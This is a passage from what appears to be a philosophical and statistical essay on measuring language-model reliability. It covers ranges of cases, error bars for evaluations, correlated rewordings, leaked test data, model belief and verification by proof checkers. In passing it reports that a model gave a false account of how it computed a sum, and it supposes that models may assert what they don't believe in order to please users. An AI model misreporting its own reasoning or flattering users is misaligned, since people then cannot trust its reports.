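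Testing a model on more grids from the same puzzle can expose a rule that only happens to fit. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right on average, but no model got all ten right on more than 24 percent of the puzzles. If each grid were an independent trial, a model with 63 percent accuracy would get all ten right on only about 1 percent of puzzles (0.63¹⁰), so the best model had probably found a rule that worked on every grid for some puzzles. On many others, it got grids right using a rule, or a way of applying one, that failed on another grid of the same puzzle.

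## Over what range of cases, and with how many trials

A person who infers rain from wet grass is nearly always right where rain is the usual cause, but often wrong in a town full of sprinklers. The inference is the same in both places, so the type of process alone doesn't determine how reliable it is. Reliability is the fraction of runs that give a true result, so it depends on which runs count. The range of cases is the set of possible inputs that count, together with the weight given to each.

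### Four possible ranges

Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, reviews the ranges that reliabilists have proposed. Goldman alone favoured different ones at different times. Another proposal, from the philosopher Peter Graham, is the subject of a long discussion by Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* Each proposal has a rough counterpart for a language model:

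| Range | What it includes | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The actual environment | The runs that occur in the real world | Deployment traffic, meaning the questions users really ask |
| Normal worlds | Situations that fit our general beliefs about the world | A benchmark of questions that experts consider typical |
| The environment a process was designed for | The circumstances in which it acquired its function | The training distribution, meaning the kinds of text the model learned from |
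| Nearby possibilities | Situations slightly different from the actual one | Small changes to the prompt |

A model's reliability can differ across these ranges of cases. Buijsman objects to using the training distribution because training data can leave out normal cases. For example, when researchers put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, a vision system mistook it for a speed limit sign. The designers' intentions are no better as a guide. GPT-3, an early large language model, could do many tasks that its designers probably never planned for, which is no reason to distrust it on the ones it did well.

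### The case for a local range

Buijsman imagines a user who can't see a picture and simply believes an AI system's description of it. The designers tested the system on pictures they had kept out of its training, and it was right over 90 percent of the time. When the description includes a dog, the user seems justified in believing that there is a dog in the picture.

However, the system does very badly over all possible inputs. Many possible arrangements of pixels are nonsense, such as static, and such systems usually can't answer "I don't know". They also fail on many realistic pictures. In a 2019 study that Buijsman cites, Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles, and a vision model misclassified 97 percent of the possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Buijsman concludes that if users can get justified beliefs from such systems at all, reliability must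 depend on a smaller, local range of inputs rather than all possible ones.

The example of static adds little to this argument. If reliability is the frequency of true results among actual runs, static hardly matters, because people almost never show it to a vision system. Buijsman's example of software that classifies faces by gender is stronger. People used it on the whole population, and it was right about 99 percent of the time for white men but only 65.3 percent of the time for the group on which it did worst. Even an average over actual use is therefore too low for white men and too high for that group.

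Buijsman limits which cases count by both the content of the output and the similarity of the input. To judge a system's report of a hammer, a tester counts the pictures in which it reports a hammer and those in which it misses one. The inputs must also differ from the actual input only in plausible ways, so a face may have somewhat different features but not a third eye. Similarity is harder to define for text. Changing "no fish" to "all fish" replaces one word but changes what can be inferred, while a complete rewording can leave the right answer the same. A tester would have to compare what the questions mean and how hard they are.

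A process can be reliable over a local range by luck. In an example from Henderson and Horgan that Buijsman discusses, Fortuna has seen only one barn, which was yellow, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. She happens to be in a region where all the yellow buildings are barns and everything else that looks like a barn is a fake. She is always right about yellow buildings there, but her beliefs seem unjustified. Buijsman therefore requires that the reliability not be accidental, and suggests that a system meets this requirement when training has adjusted it to the kind of case in question.

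A model that relies on shortcuts may meet this condition. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of inference. The study found that simple rules of thumb largely explained BERT's scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples in which these rules gave the wrong answer. Its success on the original tests was probably not accidental in Buijsman's sense, since training would have rewarded a rule that worked on similar examples.

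### Whether a narrower type would do the same work

Instead of restricting the range, one could narrow the type. "Classifying white men's faces", measured over all its runs, is exactly as reliable as "classifying faces", measured only over white men's faces. Buijsman grants that this is possible in theory but argues that the main accounts of process types rule it out:

- On Comesaña's account, the user's evidence is the same every time, namely that the system says so.
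- On Olsson's account, the type is whatever people would naturally call the process, and they would probably just say that the user believed the AI system.
- On Lyons's account, the user takes the same mental steps every time. The factors that affect the system's accuracy are hidden from the user, so they don't change how the user thinks.
- Beebe's statistical rule does give narrower types, but it keeps dividing them until it has separated the true results from the false ones.

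This is convincing about the user's thinking but less so about the system's. Buijsman says that the system follows the same steps for every input. Lyons's birdwatcher also follows the same steps for every bird, but she has sharper templates for blue jays than for crows, which makes identifying blue jays a different type of process from identifying crows. Similarly, a network that learned mostly from white men's faces plausibly has more precise features for those faces. If so, Lyons's rule already gives the narrower types when it is applied to the system rather than to the person who reads its output.

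Narrower types of this kind don't help when the world changes. Before the pandemic, fraud detectors treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. After shopping habits changed in 2020, the same purchase could go through the same computation with the same parameters and get the same verdict, but that verdict was much less likely to be right. A type defined by how the system works can capture differences in processing, but it can't separate these two periods, so changes in the world have to be specified in the range of cases.

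People can choose a range after seeing the results, just as they can choose a type. Someone who "multiplies" by adding is perfectly reliable if the range contains only 2 × 2. Buijsman replies that a range must have some minimum size and that people must choose it without regard to where the process succeeds.

### Which period counts

Reliabilists also have to say whether past results, future results or both determine how reliable a process is now. Frise argues that they have mostly ignored this question, and sets out five possible answers. Imagine a model that names the holders of public offices and gets the same number of questions every year. As its training text goes out of date, its accuracy falls from 95 percent in the first year to 75 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third. If reliability requires 80 percent, the five answers give these verdicts:

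| Frise's name | Results that count | Is the model reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The running total at every moment since first use | Never, because the total ends at 75 percent |
| Opportune | The total up to one chosen date, here the end of year two | Always (85 percent) |
| Period | One fixed period, here year one | Always (95 percent) |
| Historical | The total up to now | Yes in years one and two, no by the end of year three |
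| Proximate | Results from around the present time | Only in year one |

A solution to the generality problem would not settle which range of cases to use. Two people can agree that the type of process is "naming office-holders" and still disagree about which years count.

Frise argues that none of the five answers is acceptable. One objection is that they would make some knowledge too easy to get. Reliabilists are confident that perception justifies beliefs, and if their theory is true, perception must be right often enough during the relevant period. If that period includes the future, they could deduce that most people will never live in machines that feed them false experiences, which nobody can learn by reasoning alone. Frise also objects that a single belief's truth or falsity could push a process over the threshold and so determine whether all the beliefs it produces are justified,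 including that one. On the historical and proximate answers, a belief could even gain and lose its justification repeatedly because of errors the believer never hears about.

The sharp threshold causes much of this trouble. If justification comes in degrees, one more error in 1,000 answers lowers the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point and weakens justification only slightly, which isn't absurd. Frise's objection about armchair knowledge applies even without a threshold, but not to someone who measures a model's record instead of deducing it. The recent rate of 55 percent is the best guide to whether to trust the next name the model gives, whichever theory of justification is right.

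### Success when a model tries

Harding and Sharadin ask what a model can do rather than how often it does it. They propose that a model has a capability if there are some conditions, such as a particular style of prompt, in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding them, which doesn't require the model to have a will. Their simple test is whether the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does.

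Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. The tester discards the correct answer because it wasn't an attempt at addition. The tester calculates the success rate among the real attempts and repeats the procedure under other conditions.

Discarding the answers a model didn't really try to work out changes the range of cases, so a capability can be much more reliable than the answers a user gets. If a model really attempts 60 of 100 sums and gets 57 right, then guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right, it succeeds 95 percent of the time when it tries, but the user gets a correct answer only 67 percent of the time. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming a capability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

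They also recognise abilities that exist only in a particular setting. For example, Kevin has memorised which vases in a particular set are Ming and which are forgeries. An auctioneer who handles only those vases can safely employ him, even though he couldn't judge a new one.

### Weighting by use

Two people can agree on which cases count and still disagree about the result, because they give the cases different weights. The invented model that judged syllogisms was right 96 percent of the time when belief and logic agreed and 70 percent of the time when they conflicted. If *w* is the share of use in which they agree, then:

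overall reliability = 0.96*w* + 0.70(1 − *w*)

The model's overall accuracy is 83 percent with equal weights, 93.4 percent when belief and logic agree in 90 percent of cases in use, and 72.6 percent when they agree in only 10 percent. The weights can also change which of two models is better. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on both classes is more accurate than this one unless belief and logic agree in more than about 77 percent of cases.

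A benchmark score also weights each class by the number of questions the writers included, and these weights can differ greatly from those in actual use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Kaur notes that the queries came from ordinary users and that real attacks may be closer to the benchmarks. But without an assumption linking the test to actual use, even a perfect score puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all be in cases the test almost never includes.

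### What a clean record shows

Once testers have fixed the range and its weights, they can draw cases from it at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets *n* independent questions all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance is just 5 percent:

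upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of one in four. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model is right at least 90 percent of the time, a tester needs 29 trials without a failure. A single failure in 60 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9 to about 7.7 percent. Rare failures are especially easy to miss. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails once in 1,000 times has a 59 percent chance of answering 520 prompts without a failure.

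Many reports instead use a standard formula based on the central limit theorem, which puts the margin of error at 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) for a score of *s* on *n* questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this margin is zero when every answer is right, so ten correct answers out of ten would appear to prove that the model never fails. Even with 100 questions, the paper's simulated 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. For small tests, it recommends other methods, including a Bayesian one that initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. After ten correct answers, this method gives an upper limit of about 24 percent on the failure rate, close to the 26 percent above.

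### Rewordings are not separate trials

A tester who asks 50 questions in six wordings each gets 300 answers. Even if all are right, they don't justify an upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate, because a model that gets one wording of a question right will probably get the others right too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to all six wordings of about 70 to 85 percent of questions.

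Statisticians measure this dependence by a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if two wordings of one question are no more alike in their results than two different questions, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With *n* answers in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.6, the 300 answers give as much information as 300 / (1 + 5 × 0.6), or 75, independent ones. Adding new questions would increase this effective sample size, but adding more wordings would hardly help, because with 50 questions the effective size can never exceed 50 / 0.6, or about 83.

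Kaur warns against putting the effective size into the exact formula for the upper limit, because the effective size describes how much an average varies, not a real number of trials. For 75 trials, that formula gives 3.9 percent. A beta-binomial model, in which each question has its own failure rate, gives about 2.8 percent for the same *ρ*, which is still well above 1 percent. The tester also has to get *ρ* from another source, because a test without failures can't show whether failures would cluster.

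Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on the GSM-Symbolic templates and found that *ρ* was about 0.74 for versions of the same problem. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten versions each.

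Even a low correlation within groups (*ρ*) matters when the groups are large. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, *ρ* was only 0.17, but each prompt recurred about 25 times, so the 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance, had groups of about 45 questions built from the same rule, with a *ρ* of about 0.90. The whole test was equivalent to about 130 independent questions, and accounting for the grouping raised its margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. The test set in *KinyaMed* (2026), an extreme case, had 17,942 rows, all made from nine sentences.

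What counts as a trial depends on the range of cases a claim covers. Each new wording is a trial if the claim is about how a model handles the same 50 questions in other wordings, but each question is a trial if the claim extends to new questions. With six wordings per question, strict accuracy, which credits a question only if the model answers every wording correctly, gives 50 results instead of 300. If all 50 are successes, the upper limit on the share of questions where the model would fail at least one of six wordings is 5.8 percent.

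### Test questions that leaked into training

All these calculations assume that the test questions are a fair sample of the range. Questions that appeared in the training text aren't a fair sample of new questions, because the model may have memorised their answers. Suppose 240 of 300 independent questions leaked into the training text and the model reproduces their solutions. If it gets all 300 right, only the other 60 are evidence about new questions, so the upper limit on the error rate is 4.9 percent rather than 1 percent. Adding more leaked questions would make the score look more precise but give no more information about new ones.

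The tester usually doesn't know which questions leaked into the training data, which companies often keep private. The tester can show the model part of a test item to check whether it can complete the rest. According to Harding and Sharadin, Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of problems about cause and effect. But a model that can't complete an item may still have learned its answer, and rewording the item doesn't show for certain whether it has.

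If a company's customers ask only those 240 leaked questions, the model's score on them still accurately describes how well it does for that company, just as Kevin's record describes his work for the auctioneer. For any wider claim, the tester needs questions that were written after the model's training data was collected and that aren't new versions of old ones. Developers who divide their own data into training and test sets face the same problem, because a reworded training item can end up in the test set. *KinyaMed* avoids this by keeping all phrasings of a concept in the same set, which leaves fewer independent units for the test.

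## Where the theory of human belief fits models and where it does not

Anyone can calculate an error rate for a thermometer or an exam candidate as easily as for a language model. Goldman's theory has a narrower subject, which is when a person's belief is justified. Applying it to a model raises questions that trials cannot settle, such as whether the model believes its answers and whether any justification belongs to the model or to the person reading those answers.

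### Reliability without stated reasons

The requirement for a reliable type of process applies to models with few problems, because it does not depend on whether the process runs in a brain or on a chip. It is no easier for a model to meet than for a person.

Reliabilism doesn't require a believer to be able to state reasons, and this part of the theory also fits models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the standard example of a chicken-sexer, who sorts male chicks from female ones very accurately but has no idea how she does it. Many philosophers think she knows which chicks are male. If so, a model's failure to explain an answer, or its false explanation, doesn't by itself make the answer unjustified. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it had added 36 and 59, but this didn't make its sum less reliable.

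The same article describes someone who remembers a fact she read years ago in a reliable source but has forgotten the source. If her memory is good, her belief may well be justified. A model that recalls a fact from its training text is in a similar position, since it usually can't trace the fact to a particular document. Whether its answer is justified depends on the reliability of the training text as well as the model's recall.

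### Whether models have beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of belief into whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether those states guide action as beliefs do.

They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. The model had also learned from games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, yet it played equally well after the fourth, which is hard to explain as memorisation.

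A state can represent a board without being a belief, because beliefs also combine with desires to produce action. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Coding agents seem to fit this account quite well. They break a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that an agent rewrote a function because it believed the function was faulty. But the user sets the agent's goals, most sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a mix of training and instructions rather than a coherent set of aims.

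Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. If a slight change of wording makes a model answer differently, it is hard to say which answer it believes. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate, short-lived agent with its own beliefs. Or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe.

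These replies affect reliabilism very differently. Short-lived agents cause little difficulty because many believers can share a process type, such as recognising a maple by its leaves. An agent that exists for one question can therefore still use a process with a long record. But if models say things they don't believe, a benchmark measures how reliable their assertions are without showing how reliable their beliefs are.

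Another objection comes from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a state is a belief only if the believer can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. Developers usually fix a model's weights, its adjustable connection strengths, before release, so what the weights store can't change in response to new evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models revise their answers within a conversation, for example after seeing a few worked examples. They suggest that a model may have occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, even if what its weights store is too rigid to count as belief. Overall, they conclude that the evidence is suggestive but not decisive.

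### What it would take for a model to know something

Disagreement about whether models know things is partly disagreement about the word "know". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions to language models and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how far they agreed with each. They also tried some of the definitions on a small model, Llama-3 8B, using the fact that platypuses are mammals:

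| Knowledge requires | Reception in the survey | Does the model know it? |
|---|---|---|
| A true belief, along with belief in all that follows from it and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% of philosophers disagreed; 52% of computer scientists agreed | No |
| A true belief with a justification | 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed | Yes |
| Being in the model's store of knowledge, with no further analysis | 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreed | Trivially, if stating it is enough |
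| A true belief that comes from aiming only at the truth | 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed | Not tested |
| A true belief that supports correct predictions on related matters | 60% of philosophers disagreed; computer scientists were divided | Yes |

The model failed to meet the first definition because it also said that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. Plenty of people would say the same, treating "mammals don't lay eggs" as a rough generalisation, and nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Under a standard this strict, people wouldn't count as having knowledge either. The verdict that the model met the second definition seems too generous. The model gave correct steps when asked to explain, which shows that it can produce a justification, but its original answer may not have been based on one.

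When asked whether language models know anything now, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory: 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists. The groups were small, with about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and they were judging the models of 2024. The most popular definition of knowledge also mentions aiming at the truth, which is hard to apply to a model. That may explain why some respondents who accept that non-humans can know things deny that models do.

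### Answers in place of beliefs

Measuring a process's reliability requires outputs that can be true or false, and answers meet this requirement as well as beliefs do. Even a single answer that the model would have changed had the question been worded differently is enough, because the process that produced it still has a success rate.

A stable disposition to answer is closer to belief. A model could be described as disposed to answer "Canberra" if it does so for at least 95 percent of a stated set of wordings, with the same instructions and tools. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a related view, dispositionalism, on which believing something means being disposed to behave as if it were true. But behaving as if Canberra were the capital of Australia involves much more than naming it when asked. An agent that always names Canberra but sends a letter for the Australian parliament to Sydney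 is disposed to give the right answer without being disposed to act on it.

A tester should also count only real attempts to answer the question, as Harding and Sharadin propose for tests of capabilities. If a user asks for a speech by a character who thinks the earth is flat, for example, the speech will contain false sentences that are not errors.

With that restriction, answers can replace beliefs in any calculation of reliability, but they can't support the claim that the model is justified, because only something with beliefs can have a justified belief. Someone who denies that models have beliefs should reject that claim but can still accept every success rate.

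### What counts as one process

A person's eyesight changes slowly, so its recent record is a good guide to how reliable it is now. An operator can change a model's process in seconds by editing its standing instructions, giving it a search tool, altering how randomly it picks words or replacing it with a new version under the same name. On Lyons's theory, some of these changes alter an algorithm's parameters and others replace the algorithm, but in either case the old record may no longer apply.

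On the other hand, the operator can write all these settings down and run nearly the same process a thousand times, which nobody can do with a person. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines processes in this way for people who make predictions with the help of an AI system. It holds fixed the task, the system and the procedure by which the person consults it, so each case is one run of the same type of process. Anyone with access to a model's settings can specify its process more easily than a person's. Most users don't have that access, so they may learn very little from a chatbot's name about which process produced their answer.

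Some operators run a model several times and take the most common answer, which is a different process from taking the first answer and may be more reliable. If each run has an independent 80 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time. But if the runs all share a misconception, voting will not correct it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* makes the general point that agreement among a model's own outputs strengthens internal consistency but does not check them against the facts.

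### Where the process ends

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). The withdrawal rate of 0.4 percent counts only faults found within a day, so it is weak evidence of how often the model makes mistakes.

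The proof code matters more. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the process ends when the model has written a proof, its reliability is the model's own. If the process ends when the checker accepts the proof, its reliability depends mostly on the checker:

reliability of accepted proofs = *gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

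Here *g* is the share of the model's proofs that are right, *s* is the share of right proofs that the checker accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Suppose only 5 percent of the model's proofs are right and the checker accepts 90 percent of those (the others might be in a form it can't read). If it accepts one wrong proof in 10,000, then 99.8 percent of the accepted proofs are right. With a lenient grader that accepts one wrong proof in five, that share would fall to 19 percent.

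A very unreliable generator can therefore be part of a very reliable process. For example, multiplying the six primes confirmed them regardless of how the model had found them.

Rathkopf's *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026) defends this view for scientific AI and calls the larger process a workflow. His main example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and sometimes invents a neat fold for a stretch that has no fixed shape. Another part of the program, trained to predict errors, helps rank the candidate structures and gives each region of the top-ranked one a confidence score. The generator still invents folds, but many never reach the user, and others can be recognized as doubtful by their low scores. Because the scores are estimates, this filter is much weaker than a proof checker. It also depends on prior knowledge of proteins, and Rathkopf doubts that anyone can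 build such workflows where comparable knowledge is missing.

A proof checker establishes that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to make sure that this statement expresses the original problem. If 5 percent of the formal statements differed slightly from the original problems, about 5 percent of the proved results would not answer the question. The accompanying paper can also contain a mistake that the proof code doesn't, because the checker verifies only the code. The other 55 percent of OpenAI's papers had no such code, so their readers have to rely on the model's own accuracy or on human referees. The same model's papers therefore came from at least two types of process.

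*Grounding Without Corrective Control*, by Brett Reynolds, counts a check as part of the process, which Reynolds calls the arrangement, only if it can still affect whether someone accepts, corrects or withdraws this particular output. Without such a limit, referees, textbooks and the whole of science might count too, and everything would look reliable. Under this rule, a referee who will review a theorem next month counts for a reader who waits for the verdict, but not for one who uses the theorem today.

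### Inherited and live correction

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models reliably pass on what people have already justified. Hila uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding why the belief is well founded. In Hila's example, a person can accept that transfinite numbers exist because mathematicians say so, but only someone who understands the proof can justify the belief. Hila thinks models have something like animal knowledge but no access to the reasons behind it, so their answers are only as good as the text they learned from.

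This describes a model's recall of well-known facts quite well, but it is much less convincing for new mathematics. No one had justified OpenAI's new results in advance, so the model can't have been passing on justified conclusions. Reliability can also come from sources other than training text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved on competition problems without any new textbook, because a program rewarded correct final answers.

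Hila allows that models can find new patterns but says that people must validate them before they count as knowledge. A proof checker seems to validate a theorem without anyone following the proof. Hila could answer that people understood and justified the checker's rules, and that a theorem nobody understands still lacks something valuable. That may be right about understanding, but it gives a reliabilist no reason to doubt that the theorem is true or that believing it is justified.

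Reynolds instead explains reliability by how errors get corrected. Suppose a laboratory instrument and a language model both report that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead. The instrument's figure would have been different if the sample had contained more lead, and routine calibration would expose a fault. The model's report means the same thing, but the model may have written 3.2 because reports of this kind usually contain such numbers, regardless of how much lead is in this sample.

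A model can still benefit from corrections that people have already made. If chemists found and fixed errors before they published, their corrections shape the training text and so the model's answers. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, and this report calls it inherited correction. Learning from human text is not enough for it, because a model trained on propaganda also inherits corrections, but ones that made the text more persuasive rather than more accurate. Live correction requires a way for a newly discovered error to change the present output, such as a search, a measurement or a failed test.

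A system can have a way to detect its errors and still not correct them. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports drift, while everyone ignores the alerts. Live correction requires that information about the facts reach the system and reveal the error. The check must not simply repeat the original mistake, the error report must be specific enough to act on, and something must then change for the better.

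Training a model against a proof checker meets these conditions while the training runs. Afterward, the model keeps what it learned but can't use the checker to catch new mistakes unless someone connects one again. Similarly, a model may accept a correction during a conversation and then repeat the error to the next user, because the conversation didn't change its weights.

A model can be reliable without live correction. With no search tool, it can name capital cities almost perfectly, because many texts repeat them and they seldom change. That success doesn't show that it will be right about office-holders, because those answers go out of date. Knowing whether a model's answers are corrected live therefore helps a tester predict which cases a success rate will hold for. In mathematics, unusually, the facts never change, but a live checker is still useful because a new proof can be wrong.

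### The model's justification and the user's

Even if a model has no beliefs, a person who reads its answer may form one, and a reliabilist can ask whether that belief is justified. Durán (2025) takes this approach in *Beyond transparency*, with a theory he calls computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. The person doesn't need to see how the algorithm works.

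Durán adds that people must have designed, written and maintained the algorithm with the help of what he calls reliability indicators. He groups these into three kinds:

- technical performance, such as accuracy and tests against independent data;
- a connection with established science, including the knowledge of the experts who helped to build it;
- acceptance by a wider community after debate and attempts to repeat its results.

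Durán wants more than accuracy because accuracy can mislead. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and it classified about 95 percent of them correctly. Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing its classifications, because crime depends on law and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects it with the distance between a person's eyes.

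Ordinary reliabilism can reach the same verdict by asking which cases count toward reliability. About 40 percent of the photographs showed people whom the researchers had classed as criminals. Suppose the network were right 95 percent of the time about both groups, and a town used it on 10,000 residents, only 100 of them criminals. It would correctly flag 95 of the criminals and wrongly flag 495 of the other residents, so only 16 percent of its accusations would be true. The real share would probably be even lower, since the network may have relied on differences between the two sets of photographs that don't exist in the town. So it seems better to treat Durán's indicators as evidence that an algorithm is reliable than as part of what reliability is. A network with no scientific theory behind it is suspect because it is less likely to succeed in other settings.

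Durán accepts that reliability can be local. He reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States but often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. This disagreement is a good reason for a Danish hospital not to rely on the American record, even if the program was not always wrong when it disagreed. Buijsman's argument for a local range is similar.

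Ramón Alvarado, whose objection Rathkopf discusses, thinks that serious scientific use of a system requires knowing how and why it fails, and that nobody can trace a large network's errors to particular steps. Rathkopf replies that users of a workflow need to know only when errors tend to occur, so they can filter them out or treat the output with caution. A user of a proof checker needs to know even less, because the checker rejects a bad proof whatever caused the mistake.

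A harder problem for Durán's definition is that it mentions only the algorithm. Suppose a user believes whatever any chatbot tells him. He has five on his phone, one that is right 95 percent of the time and four that are right 50 percent of the time. He picks one at random and happens to open the good one. By Durán's definition his belief is justified, but his process of picking a chatbot at random and believing it is right only 59 percent of the time. Goldman's theory applies to the process that causes the user's belief, and that process includes how he picks a source.

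The user's justification can therefore be worse than the model's record suggests, or better, as when a mathematician uses a model that is usually wrong but believes only what a proof checker has accepted. Rathkopf adds that a user can gain knowledge through a reliable workflow without knowing that it is reliable. This follows from reliabilism, which does not require the chicken-sexer to study her own record. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disputed that reliability alone is always enough for knowledge.

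### The clairvoyant

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of BonJour's best-known case, from 1980. A woman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but also good reason to think that no such power exists. Her clairvoyance causes her to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour argues that her belief is not justified, although a reliable process produced it, because it is irrational for her to rely on a power she thinks is unreal.

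For a belief to be justified, Goldman's theory also requires that the person had no other reliable process available that would have led her not to hold it. The clairvoyant could have considered the scientific evidence and given up her belief, so it is unjustified.

Suppose a model can name the town where a photograph was taken and is right 95 percent of the time, although nobody can say which details it uses. Its training text includes many reliable reports that models can't do this. If the model can take those reports into account, it is in the same position as the clairvoyant, and its answer is also unjustified under Goldman's condition.

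The word "available" is a problem here because a model has so many processes available to it. Suppose it has a calculator but multiplies two numbers without using it. If its answer is wrong, the calculator would have corrected it, so the answer counts as unjustified. If its answer is right, the calculator would have given the same answer, so the condition doesn't rule it out. Justification then depends entirely on whether the answer is true, which defeats the purpose of the theory. A reliabilist can avoid this by counting only processes that use information the model already has, which excludes tools that would supply more. The theory needs the same restriction for a person with a calculator in her pocket, but the problem is more pressing for models because they use tools so often.

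BonJour also considered a clairvoyant with no evidence for or against her power. Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp is similar. Surgeons have secretly put a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and he doesn't know why he has them. Goldman's extra condition doesn't rule out that these beliefs are justified, since neither person has contrary evidence to consider. Some reliabilists accept that the beliefs are justified, while critics say that these people believe blindly.

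This objection seems weaker when the subject is a model. Truetemp seems at fault because he never questions beliefs that should strike him as odd from his own point of view. A model that has no such point of view can't be at fault for ignoring it, and its answers are more like the readings of the device in Truetemp's head. If a model does keep track of its own past accuracy, the objection becomes somewhat stronger.

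The Truetemp objection is just as strong when applied to the user. Someone who installs an unknown program and believes its temperature readings without evidence that they are accurate has no more reason to trust them than Truetemp has to trust his own beliefs about the temperature, even if the program is excellent. Most users are better placed because they have seen a model succeed or heard about its record from others. Their belief comes from a process that includes this evidence, and a reliabilist can assess how good such evidence usually is.

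In 1986 Goldman suggested that a process justifies beliefs if it is reliable in normal worlds, meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Clairvoyance fails this test because we don't think it exists. The test is awkward to apply to models, because whether a model's process justifies beliefs could depend on what people happen to believe about machines. For example, a machine that works out where a photograph was taken would have seemed fantastic in 1986 but seems ordinary now.

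In 1988 Alvin Goldman distinguished strong justification, which requires a process that really is reliable, from weak justification, which a blameless person can have by using a process that their community wrongly considers reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a community that trusts astrology. The distinction applies well to chatbot users. A person whose colleagues all trust a chatbot for legal citations, and who has no reason to doubt it, may be blameless for believing a citation that it made up. Their belief would be weakly justified, but that wouldn't make the chatbot's next citation any more likely to be real.

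### The new evil demon

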